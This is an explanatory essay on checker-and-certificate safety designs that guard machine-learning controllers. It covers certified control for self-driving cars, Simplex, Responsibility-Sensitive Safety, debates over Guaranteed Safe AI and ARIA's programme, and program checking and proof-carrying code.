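# Checker-and-certificate safety for machine-learning controllers outside driving: which domains could adopt it

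## How a small checker can guard a learned controller

A checker-and-certificate design is a safety architecture for machines whose control software is too complex to verify. The complex part, the controller, must submit each proposed action with a certificate, which is evidence in a fixed form that the action is safe. A small program, the checker, tests that evidence before the action reaches the brakes, motors or valves. If the evidence fails, a simple, trusted fallback behaviour takes over. The controller can contain neural networks and can be badly wrong, so long as it cannot produce a passing certificate for an unsafe action.

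Daniel Jackson and colleagues at MIT developed the design for self-driving cars with the Toyota Research Institute. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of it. Engineers could in principle use the same design in a train, an aircraft, a robot arm or an insulin pump, though these differ from a car in what their sensors measure and in what happens when the machine stops.

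### Why proof and testing both fall short

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a statement of what the program should do. This takes a lot of work even for ordinary code. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, whose proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took 25 to 30 person-years. With neural networks, the lack of a specification is a bigger problem than the amount of work. Engineers train a network to find pedestrians because nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a pedestrian looks like.

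As of 2021, the proof techniques also struggled with the size of these networks and with their non-linear functions. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still describe neural network verification as an open problem. In one contest problem they give as an example, the tool has to prove that no change to a single image of a handwritten digit, within a small threshold, alters the network's answer. Other contest problems encode safety constraints, but each covers only the inputs that somebody specified in advance, while a car's camera continually produces new ones.

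The alternative is to drive the car and count accidents. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how far it would have to go. In 2013, 1.09 people died in the United States for every 100 million miles driven. If a car has a probability R of getting through any one mile without a fatal failure, its chance of getting through n miles is Rⁿ. A clean run of n miles therefore demonstrates a reliability of R with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ, which rearranges to

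n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

Showing with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have a fatality rate of at most 1.09 per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Jackson and colleagues use this figure and add that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence.

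Waymo, the robotaxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the RAND distance. By its own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. Crash counts can therefore be used to assess safety for the more common harms, but Waymo still lacks the miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. Its totals also combine many software releases, and the evidence arrived after the cars had gone into service. Before each release, Waymo relies instead on a safety case, which is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that the system is safe enough.

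### The trusted base, and what Simplex leaves unguarded

A safety case is easier to make when fewer parts of the system can break the safety guarantee. Those parts are called the trusted base. In encrypted messaging, for example, the network can be completely insecure as long as the programs that encrypt and decrypt at the two ends are correct, because a component without the key cannot read a message or alter it undetected. The designer still has to show that failures outside the trusted base cannot break the guarantee, and that the parts outside cannot interfere with the parts inside.

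Control engineers applied this idea to machines well before self-driving cars. Jackson and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 777, in which a complex controller flies the aircraft while a secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps it within the earlier design's envelope. The general form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in 2001. It runs a complex, high-performing controller, which may use neural networks, in parallel with a conservative, carefully verified one. The designer defines a safe region of states, which excludes outcomes such as a collision, and inside it a smaller recovery region, from which the verified controller can always keep the machine safe. The complex controller stays in charge while the machine is in the recovery region, and the verified controller takes over at the boundary.

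That switching rule is only as reliable as the machine's estimate of its own state. In a standard Simplex design, both controllers use the same interpreted sensor data, so the software that turns raw readings into "the road is clear for 80 metres" is part of the trusted base. If that software misses a stationary truck, the car appears to be well inside the recovery region and no switch occurs. Switching would not help much, since the verified controller would rely on the same incorrect data.

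This is the wrong part to leave unguarded in a car. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined four fatal collisions under autonomous control for which investigators had published reports. In three of them, the car failed to detect a large object in its path: a truck, a white semi-trailer and a crash attenuator. In the fourth, the software kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring them. Bansal and colleagues caution that these failures did not necessarily cause the crashes, but none of the four looks like a steering or braking failure.

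### Three demands on a checker

Jackson and colleagues first considered the obvious repair, giving the checker its own, simpler perception, but gave it up. Their reasons start from three requirements for any checker. It should be *verifiable*, meaning small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing. It should be *tolerant*, intervening only when the proposed action is a real risk, because false refusals such as braking hard on an empty motorway are themselves dangerous. It should be *sensitive*, protecting the car across a wide range of ordinary conditions, so that it rarely lets unsafe actions through (false acceptances). Merely softening a collision that the car could have avoided does not count as protection.

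It is easy to build a checker that has any two of the three properties: verifiable, sensitive and tolerant. A checker that never lets the car move is verifiable and sensitive, and one that never intervenes is verifiable and tolerant. Automatic emergency braking, which uses radar to brake when a car ahead is very close, is not sensitive enough because it may act too late to prevent the crash. Checkers that apply safe-distance rules to the output of the car's full perception system can be both tolerant and sensitive, but the perception system then becomes part of the trusted base again, which makes verification infeasible.

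Snow makes the conflict concrete. LiDAR, a sensor that fires laser pulses and measures the distance to whatever reflects them, picks up snowflakes as well as solid objects. Software that tells the two apart is complex, which counts against verification. A simple checker would skip that step and set a threshold on the share of points that lie dangerously near. If it needs 90% of the points to be near before it intervenes, it will miss a motorcycle, which blocks only a small part of the view. If 10% is enough, a snowfall on an empty road will stop the car. (The paper's own text attaches the two thresholds to the opposite errors, but the trade-off is the same.)

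This is Jackson and colleagues' judgement about cars, not a proven result, and later work gives some reason to doubt it. Bansal and colleagues built a monitor with its own perception, which the argument rules out. They dropped everything that collision avoidance does not need, including recognition of what an obstacle is, and used Depth Clustering, a classical algorithm that groups LiDAR reflections geometrically and runs in 40 milliseconds on one processor core of an embedded computer. For an algorithm like this, they can specify when detection is certain. In their simplified illustration, the detector always finds an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least ax + b, where a and b depend on the LiDAR. If every object on the road is taller than 10 cm, the formula gives the distance at which the detector is certain to detect any of them. That distance and the car's braking ability determine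 a maximum safe speed.

The guarantee holds only under stated constraints, and the evaluation used recorded sensor data and simulation. Still, the results suggest that a checker with its own perception is feasible where a geometric algorithm is good enough. The case for certificates is stronger where the raw data first needs sophisticated cleaning or interpretation.

### The LiDAR certificate, step by step

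In certified control, Jackson and colleagues' architecture, the controller does the hard work of finding an action and the checker examines only the result. The design relies on the fact that finding a solution is often much harder than checking one, as does proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof of its own safety. A certificate contains the proposed action, a selection of sensor readings signed by the sensor that took them, and optionally some interpretive data, meaning the conclusion the readings are supposed to support. The designer decides in advance what form the certificate takes and why a passing one implies safety, so at run time the checker only has to apply the test.

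The worked example supports only one action, continuing straight ahead. The controller takes a full LiDAR scan and removes points that have few neighbours, since an isolated reflection is probably a snowflake. It arranges the remaining points in horizontal rows and gives each row a nominal height. It then adds the car's stopping distance d, three maximum spacings a, b and c, and the edges of a rectangle that represents the cross-section of the lane ahead.

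Each point is f metres forward, r metres to the right and u metres up. Because the points come from objects at different distances, the checker projects each one along its line of sight onto an imaginary screen d metres ahead, where its position is (r·d/f, u·d/f). It then makes three checks.

- Distance: every point satisfies f ≥ d, so nothing in the certificate is closer than the stopping distance.
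- Spread: on the screen, every row runs from the left edge of the lane rectangle to the right edge, and the row heights run from the top to the bottom.
- Density: on the screen, neighbouring points in a row are at most a apart, neighbouring row heights are at most b apart, and no point strays more than c from the height of its row.

A laser pulse that returns from beyond d must have crossed empty space to get there, so every accepted point is direct physical evidence that one line is clear out to d. Together, the points give a set of clear lines with known gaps between them. An obstacle nearer than d and bigger than those gaps would block at least one line, and the LiDAR would have recorded a closer reflection.

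Suppose the filter mistakes a fallen branch for snow. If the controller keeps the branch's points, they lie closer than d and the distance check fails. If it leaves them out, the density check fails, because the branch blocked the pulses that would have reached the scene behind it and the rows now have a gap wider than a. The controller could then pass only by inventing points, which the sensor's signature is meant to prevent. Real snowflakes can be removed without failing the density check because each one blocks very little, provided the snow is fairly even and not a white-out.

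The sensor limits how fine the mesh can be. *Certified Control* (Chow, Richmond and colleagues), an earlier version of the same paper, describes a setting that rules out obstacles as narrow as 3.5 cm at 3.7 metres, but only those at least 90 cm wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. At that speed the certificate would rule out a car in the lane but not a motorcycle. Such a certificate took up about 3 kilobytes, and checking it took tens of milliseconds. A finer mesh would increase both proportionately.

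### What the tests and proofs cover

The group tested this on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car with a 16-row LiDAR unit and a camera. The car could not measure its speed accurately, so the checker always assumed the maximum. To simulate snow, they dropped confetti-like paper in front of the car. The controller filtered out the confetti, and the checker accepted the certificate when there was enough space ahead. To simulate fallen branches, they hung plastic cables in the way and altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered them out. The checker found the gap and rejected the certificate. The confetti trial tests tolerance and the cable trial tests sensitivity, although the paper's text swaps the two labels, contrary to its own definitions. Jackson and colleagues report neither the number of trials nor error rates, so the tests show that the mechanism works but give little evidence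 of how often it would fail. In *Testing certified control for LIDAR and vision perception*, an MIT master's thesis on the physical and simulated tests, Wang (2020) claims success "in simple scenarios", which seems about right.

The checker came to 32 lines of code against 2,162 for the controller, a ratio of almost 70. Most of the controller's lines, 2,064, belong to two general-purpose libraries, and the group wrote only the 98 that generate certificates. But this controller did only basic snow filtering with no machine learning, and a real one would be vastly larger while the checker stayed the same. The 32 lines are from a tidied version of the checker that the group wrote for the proof. The version on the car, which Chow and colleagues counted at 82 lines, had to sort the points itself. Moving that job to the controller shortened the checker and removed Python's sorting function from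 the trusted base.

The safety argument requires showing that the code meets its specification and that the specification implies safety. The group proved the first part by hand, annotating the program with statements of what must hold before and after each loop. The proof is nearly trivial because the code is so short, which is the purpose of using a small checker. The second part relies on a lemma about points on a line: if the first and last points lie within δ of the two ends of an interval, and no two neighbours are more than δ apart, then any segment of the interval longer than δ contains at least one point. The group proved the lemma on paper and also searched for counterexamples with up to 100 points using Z3, an automated theorem prover, which found none.

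Z3 checked only this one-dimensional lemma. The extension to two dimensions is argued informally, and the published guarantee for that case looks slightly too strong. It rules out obstacles wider than a and taller than b + c. But the points in one row may all sit c above their nominal height while those in the row below sit c below theirs, so the gap between the rows can reach b + 2c. The bound is easy to correct, but the problem shows that even with a 32-line checker, the surrounding argument needs scrutiny as well as the code.

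The LiDAR points were also not yet signed, so the car's checker used them without authenticating them. The group timed several signing methods and found that a hash with a shared secret could sign and verify 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds.

### Lane lines, a harder kind of evidence

The group designed a second certificate, for the camera, to support the controller's claim about where the lane is. It contains the image, two curves for the purported lane lines as seen from above, and the data needed to map between that view and the camera's. The checker first tests whether the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet on an American freeway. It then uses classical image processing to find edges and bright areas in the image, and measures how well each curve lines up with them.

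The checker caught several faulty lane detections in recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, which corrected them all by itself within a few seconds. The checker also rejected some correct ones when queuing cars hid the lines or the paint had faded. Checking took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is too slow for production according to the paper. The checker has 325 lines of code and a naive lane finder has 1,072, a much narrower gap than for LiDAR. Nobody has verified this checker.

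The group did implement signing for this certificate. The sensor timestamped and signed each image, and the checker ordered a stop if 0.8 seconds passed without a certificate. The checker caught all four simple malicious controllers the group wrote, including one that sent altered images and one that sent old ones.

Jackson and colleagues regard the lane certificate as inherently less trustworthy than the LiDAR one. A LiDAR point records a physical fact about the space in front of the car, whereas a pixel does so only with context, and a lane line is a social convention. Sunlight on a concrete barrier can look just like a lane line. To handle that case, they built a third certificate, which adds LiDAR points lying on the purported lines and has the checker confirm that these points are on the ground. In a test with one row of tape stuck to a raised platform, the checker correctly rejected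 the certificate. However, the controller gave no evidence for its estimate of where the ground is, so the estimating software became part of the trusted base again.

### Admitted limits, and the record since

The LiDAR certificate rules out only obstacles that exceed the mesh in both width and height, so it can miss a tall thin pole or a slanting bar. Thin horizontal objects are even harder to rule out because the scanner's rows sit at fixed angles and the gaps between them widen with distance. The checker also uses only shape and size, so it can't distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock. The paper argues that such limits weaken the property the checker guarantees without making the guarantee less credible. That is fair, but a passenger's safety depends on both.

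The architecture itself also has limits. If a bug makes the controller assemble a poor certificate, the checker will reject it and stop the car, even on a clear road. Jackson and colleagues find this reasonable where stopping is harmless, but concede that it is more problematic where the intervention is itself risky. For some problems, checking an answer is also about as hard as finding one, so the checker would have to repeat the controller's work.

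The most basic assumption behind this approach is that a logical argument can justify what the controller does. An end-to-end network, which turns camera images directly into steering commands, provides no such argument and selects no evidence for one. It is unclear how far this rules out such networks, because the checker can check a certificate from any source. A designer could therefore add a separate program that looks for evidence to support whatever the network proposes. That would work for a claim such as "the lane ahead is empty", but it would be hard for a manoeuvre whose safety depends on what other drivers are about to do.

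The car project does not appear to have reached road vehicles. MIT CSAIL's *An Interlock for Self Driving Cars*, a project page last updated in April 2022, reports successful tests of the LiDAR checker in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, along with a patent filing and partial funding from Toyota. It mentions no road vehicle that uses the design. Bansal and colleagues' later work on cars addresses the same perception failures without certificates, while other researchers have applied the certificate idea to railways.

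### Three kinds of certificate and five conditions

Outside driving, the checker often tests something other than sensor readings. The variants have no settled names, so the names here are descriptive. An *evidence certificate* consists of selected sensor readings and the conclusion they are said to support, like the LiDAR and lane certificates. A *plan certificate* is a proposed motion or setting that the checker tests against a model of the machine. It often includes a safe fallback, such as a braking movement that brings a robot to a standstill after its planned path for the next second. A *standing certificate* is a mathematical function or set, proved in advance, that the checker evaluates at the machine's current state. Examples are the recovery region in Simplex and a barrier function, which is non-negative throughout a safe set and comes with a condition on the control inputs that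 keeps the state inside that set.

The choice affects what remains in the trusted base. Only an evidence certificate includes evidence for a claim about the outside world. With a plan or a standing certificate, the checker gets the current state from sensors and estimation software, which must therefore be trusted. That may be a minor requirement for a tank with a pressure gauge, but for a car with a camera it brings back the problem that Simplex left open.

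Whichever kind it uses, a domain has to meet five conditions.

1. The hazard must be testable, which means that engineers can write it as a condition a program can evaluate.
2. Checking a certificate must be much cheaper and simpler than searching for a safe action.
3. The evidence must be trustworthy: it has to reach the checker fresh and unaltered, and it has to bear on the hazard.
4. Refusal must be safe, so that whenever the checker says no, the fallback can bring the machine to a condition in which it can remain without causing harm.
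5. The error rates must be tolerable, with false acceptances rare enough for the harm at stake and false refusals rare enough that operators do not switch the checker off.

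## Writing the hazard as a condition a program can test

A checker can compare numbers but cannot judge whether an action is harmful, so the first step in a new domain is to replace "do no harm" with a condition on measurable quantities, such as pressure, distance or time. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call such a condition a safety specification in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They add that many specifications also need a world model, a mathematical description of how the machine's actions change its surroundings. For example, a checker applying the specification "the pressure must stay below 10 bar" to a proposed valve opening needs a model of how fast the pressure will then rise.

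The easiest hazards to write down are limits on one variable. The hardest depend on what an action means for the people it affects.

### A limit on one variable

Take a tank that must not overflow. The liquid stands at height h, the tank has a cross-section of A square metres and a rim at height H, and the inlet delivers at most q cubic metres per second. If the inlet valve takes T seconds to close, the checker can allow filling to continue as long as

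h + qT/A ≤ H.

With q = 0.05, A = 5 and T = 20, the level can rise another 20 cm after the checker refuses, so the checker has to refuse once the liquid is within 20 cm of the rim. A gauge supplies h, and the other values come from the plant's drawings. The condition still assumes that the valve closes on time and that nobody opens a second inlet.

### Separation in space

Collisions are harder because the outcome depends on at least two moving things. The best-known condition for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) aims for a car that never causes a collision and leaves room for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It does not aim for absolute safety, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from driving into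 it, and a rule that forbade such positions would keep the car off the road. The standard comes from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

Their simplest rule covers one car following another in a single lane. In the worst case, the front car brakes hard, the rear car goes on accelerating until it responds, and then both brake to a standstill. The rear car avoids a collision if the gap at the start is at least

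d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- ρ, the rear car's response time;
- a, the highest acceleration the rear car may use during that time;
- b_min, the weakest braking the rear car will apply afterwards;
- b_max, the hardest braking expected of the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the gap required. Comparing the cars' starting and stopping positions is enough because b_min is smaller than b_max. After the two speeds become equal, the front car is the slower one, and the gap shrinks until both cars stop.

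Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car then needs a gap of 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m, which it covers in about two seconds.

Traffic doesn't make the calculation much harder, because the checker works out a limit on acceleration for each neighbouring car separately and applies the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions to make this possible. If they had also required a front car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, that could conflict with its duty to brake for the car ahead, and the checker would have to calculate the limits for all the cars together.

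### Assumptions about other people

The rear car can measure the two speeds, and its designer can fix and test ρ, a and b_min. But b_max describes the front car, and the rear car cannot know it. If the front car can stop instantly, for instance by hitting a stationary lorry, the last term disappears and the required gap grows to 65.4 m. If the designer assumes b_max = 6 and the front car actually brakes at 8, the formula gives a required gap of 32.0 m, which is 8.3 m too short.

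No value of b_max removes this problem. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note, an infinite value means treating every car ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the parameters, as a list of what a driver may assume about others. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, calls the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving fundamentally social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. The value of one parameter in a formula about distances therefore contains a judgement about acceptable behaviour.

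Other domains need similar assumptions. A separation rule for a robot arm depends on how fast a person might walk towards it, and a rule for a power grid depends on how much generation might fail at once. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that, where people are too complex to predict, the model should specify a set of possible behaviours and the verifier should require safety for all of them. RSS already does this, since its guarantee covers every way of braking up to b_max. The designer then has to justify only the limits of the set, which is much easier than justifying a prediction.

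### Rules over time

Some hazards depend on the order and timing of events. Under the RSS distance rule, when the gap becomes too short, the car may accelerate by at most a for the next ρ seconds, and then must brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it stops, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. To enforce this, a checker has to remember when the gap became too short. The LiDAR checker from the certified control project has no such memory, because Jackson and colleagues designed it to evaluate each certificate independently. They list accumulating evidence across frames as future work.

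Engineers often write rules of this kind in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "whenever the alarm sounds, the pump stops within five seconds". A running program can test such a rule only if every breach shows up at a definite moment. A breach of "the door must eventually close" never does, because the door could always close later, so the rule needs a deadline to be testable.

Rules can also conflict, as when a car can avoid a cyclist only by crossing a solid line. For driving, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a rulebook, a ranked set of rules in which some pairs may be left unranked. They pair it with a smaller core specification that a backup system would maintain when the car encounters situations its designers did not model. A checker for the core rules alone would be much simpler but would guarantee less.

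### Appearance and meaning

A program cannot test a condition such as "stop if there is a pedestrian ahead" without a definition of a pedestrian. Standardised objects are easier to define. For example, an engineer can describe a railway sign by its prescribed shape and colours.

For everything else, the most useful approach is to rewrite the hazard so that the object's identity no longer matters. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that engineers can sometimes define safety for a whole vehicle even where they can't define correct behaviour for its object detector. For example, the condition "nothing solid within the stopping distance" protects pedestrians without requiring the checker to identify them. This condition is cruder and, like the LiDAR certificate, also stops the car for harmless objects. A designer can also use a neural network to recognise the concept and write logical rules that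 apply to its outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues place this at level 4 on their scale of specifications, which runs from 0 (none) to 7 (everything humans might want in every context). This approach suits a checker poorly because it makes the network part of the trusted base.

"Do not hand a child something dangerous" is even harder to write as a testable condition. Perfect recognition of children and objects would not be enough, because scissors are ordinary classroom equipment for a nine-year-old but a hazard for a toddler, and a grape is both food and a choking risk. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate, meaning that people disagree about the edge cases. They state the specification for their example household robot, that no harm should come to humans, only in plain words.

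Designers can fall back on a proxy, such as "no blades and nothing small enough to swallow". But a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop tracking it once a system optimises against it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Learned controllers are particularly exposed to this, because if engineers reward a controller during training for passing the checker, they also reward any harmful action that the proxy misses.

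A list can be more robust than a proxy because people make the judgement in advance and the checker only has to look up the answer. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, defends this approach for machines that synthesise DNA. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would refuse to make anything else. A household robot could likewise hand a child only approved toys that carry a machine-readable tag. It would refuse many harmless objects, and the list would still have to specify which toys suit which child.

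### A wrong test and a wrong condition

A checker can miss a harm in two ways. It may test the condition wrongly because of a programming error, a wrong unit or a false reading, or it may correctly test a condition that does not cover the harm.

Proof helps with errors in the rule's mathematics and in the code. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the RSS rule for cars in line and uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion, to prove that cars obeying the rule do not collide. The steps from the model to the Python code preserve the proof. Monitors derived from the same model then check whether simulated cars move as the model assumes, and any counterexample is used to revise the model. The proof rules out many errors in the mathematics and code, but it assumes the condition, so it can't show that the condition is the right one.

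Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ran into the second problem while drafting their rules. Their first attempt made the rear car responsible whenever it hit the car in front. They then imagined two cars driving slowly uphill, with the front one rolling backwards into the other. The draft rule would wrongly put the rear car at fault, so the full model treats cars moving towards each other separately.

Imagined cases include only what the designer thinks of, so a practical test should also use real ones. The designer collects reports of accidents in the domain, including those that happened under human control, and works backwards from each accident.

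1. Reconstruct the quantities in the condition for the period before the harm, using what was really there and not what the sensors reported.
2. Find the moment, if there was one, when the condition became false.
3. Work out whether the fallback, starting at that moment, would have prevented the harm.

If the condition became false early enough to prevent the accident, it covers that accident, and any remaining weakness lies in the evidence or the checker's code. If it became false too late, the margins or the assumptions about others are wrong. If it stayed true throughout, it doesn't cover that kind of harm. For example, the overflow condition above would stay true while a plant destroyed a tank by filling it with the wrong chemical, because the level would never be too high. One of the fatal collisions that Bansal and colleagues examined, which involved a crash attenuator, probably belongs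 in the first group. A stopping-distance condition evaluated on the attenuator's true position should have become false before the impact, so the weak point was perception.

The share of past harm that a condition would have prevented, weighted by severity, is a rough measure of its value. There is at least one precedent for cars. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, lists a study that applied the rules to pre-crash scenarios from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. The test has a gap, since a learned controller may cause accidents that no human operator ever did. Near-miss reports and deliberately strange simulations can narrow the gap but won't close it.

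### How far can such conditions reach?

Researchers disagree sharply about how many domains allow conditions like these. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, are among the most optimistic. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces either a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. As in a checker-and-certificate design, checking a proof is the easy part, and a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it.

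Writing specifications is already routine in automated controller design, for example for collision avoidance in robotics and for medical-device software. Engineers can write the world model's equations by hand where the environment is known or controllable, as they have for aircraft controllers. In more complex settings, AI systems could write the model as a readable program for human experts to audit. The most ambitious version would be a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics.

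Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, the bound falls from 90% after 100 steps to 37% after 1,000, which a controller making ten decisions a second reaches in under two minutes. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

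Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) disputes that such models are available. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with the rules, nobody could measure the initial conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the Guaranteed Safe AI paper took shape, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving what a DNA sequence does in a human body would take quantum chemistry and knowledge that biologists do not have. Even a self-described "great proponent" of proof-carrying code, commenting on Dickson's essay, found the proposals for the physical world "wildly unrealistic".

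Nora Ammann, another co-author of the paper, answers these critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model does not have to be exact as long as its statements are true. "The temperature will stay below 50" can be reliable even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Engineers call such a model a sound over-approximation because it allows for everything that could happen and some things that could not. For biology, she proposes testing whether any protein in a virus could help it enter a human cell, without simulating the whole body. She concedes that this would also block some helpful gene therapies. To address the worry about long time spans, she suggests verifying each plan only for a short period and switching to a backup controller if the next one fails.

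Hatfield-Dodds disagreed in a reply under the post, calling it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible or that anyone will verify non-trivial safety properties. He also complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they defend feasibility, but about advanced AI in general when they defend importance. He added that a real guarantee would make it pointless to monitor the system at run time.

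That last point seems wrong for the machines considered here. A guarantee such as the RSS one depends on assumptions, and a monitor can check whether they hold, although a car may detect too late that the vehicle ahead is braking harder than b_max. RSS is also a non-trivial property with a machine-checked proof, so his objection is too broad if it applies to every physical system. It is much stronger against conditions that involve human biology, psychology or open-ended language. Ammann herself excludes chatbots and problems that depend on what particular individuals will do. She thinks the approach best suits domains with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

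A more theoretical objection comes from Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, which reports work in progress showing that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. The objection is weaker against a design with certificates, because every "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem has a short proof that a program can check quickly, and the untrusted controller can search for that proof.

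### ARIA's programme

The largest practical trial of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in mid-2024. In a 2024 notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, ARIA listed the applications it was considering: energy systems, infectious disease, climate and weather prediction, aircraft and spaceflight dynamics, and robots in human environments. The first phase was for finding out what users needed and gathering data and tests. Two to four teams would then receive significant funding to apply the programme's tools in their domains.

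According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped the planned second-phase call for cyber-physical applications, in which software interacts with physical processes, and made cybersecurity the main focus. First-phase projects continue to their scheduled end, and ARIA is considering extensions for a few. The page features one of these projects, SAILS, which is led by the start-up HASH and works on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and begun working with industrial partners. SAILS is developing planning software rather than a checker that guards a motor or a valve.

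In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction. AI capabilities had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building general verification tools. International agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers had also become less likely. Ammann, who now directs the programme, still lists industrial process control, medical-device controllers, aircraft and robots among possible applications, but for later, as the tools mature. In August 2026 ARIA was reviewing new funding applications in quarterly batches and expected to fund a few projects. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

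Ammann gave two reasons for the change of plan, and neither was that teams had tried and failed to write conditions for physical systems, so the change does not count against her side of the dispute. But Hatfield-Dodds had called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project, and ARIA has postponed the work that might have produced one for physical machines.

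## Choosing a certificate that is easier to check than to find

Once engineers have written a hazard as a testable condition, every proposed action has to be shown to meet it. In a checker-and-certificate design, the controller does most of that work, so the design is worthwhile only where checking the result is much easier than producing it.

Factoring is a simple example. A program that looks for factors of 8,051 by trying each prime in turn succeeds on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Anyone can then check the pair 83 and 97 with one multiplication. Doubling the number of digits roughly squares the number of candidate divisors, while long multiplication takes only about four times as many steps. The check works equally well whether the factors came from a careful algorithm or a lucky guess, so the idea suits a controller that nobody can verify.

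### From program checking to proof-carrying code

Computer scientists have long used the fact that some answers are easier to check than to find to deal with programs they cannot trust. In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1989) studied how to check the answers of programs that return only their ordinary output. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) also required the program to return a certificate with each answer to make it easy to check.

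Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher came to this view because of a bug in LEDA, their software library. LEDA included a program that tests whether a network of points and lines can be drawn flat with no lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network that the program had classified as impossible to draw this way, along with a correct drawing of it. They needed some days to find the error, although the algorithm was known to be correct. They then changed the program to return evidence for both answers. For "yes" it returns a description of the drawing, and for "no" it returns one of two small forbidden patterns inside the network. The program has about 900 lines of code, and its checkers have 130. For another LEDA program, which pairs up as many points as possible, the figures are 280 and 26.

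To check a "no", a user has to understand why the forbidden patterns cannot be drawn flat, which takes a few lines of argument. The user does not need the much harder theorem that every network that cannot be drawn flat contains one of these patterns. Likewise, a machine's designer need not prove that the controller will always find a certificate. If the controller finds none, the result is a false refusal rather than an accident.

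McConnell and colleagues require that a certificate be easy to test and that there be a simple proof that any answer passing the test is correct. A complete log of the program's calculations fails the second requirement, because replaying it is easy but proves the answer correct only if the program is correct. If a designer instead defines the test as "the answer is right", no further proof is needed, but the checker has to solve the original problem.

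A certificate can prove that something does not exist, such as a shorter route. Suppose a 4 km road joins A to B, a 7 km road joins A to C, and a 2 km road joins B to C. A route planner reports that the shortest distances from A are 4 km to B and 6 km to C. The checker tests that no road offers a shortcut, meaning that the reported distance at one end never exceeds the reported distance at the other end plus the length of the road. It also tests that each place except A has a road that accounts for its distance exactly, as the 2 km road from B does for C. If both tests succeed, no shorter route exists, and the checker has examined each road only a few times.

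Proof-carrying code extends the idea from correct answers to safe behaviour. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted an operating system to run small programs from untrusted users inside its kernel, where a faulty program could corrupt the rest of the system. Their examples were packet filters, which decide whether an application should receive an incoming network message. The operating system publishes a safety policy, for instance that a filter may write only to its own scratch memory. The user then submits the filter along with a proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel uses the filter's instructions to work out which statement needs proving, and it accepts only a proof of that statement. It therefore rejects a filter that comes with a valid proof of something else, or one that has been altered so that it breaks the policy.

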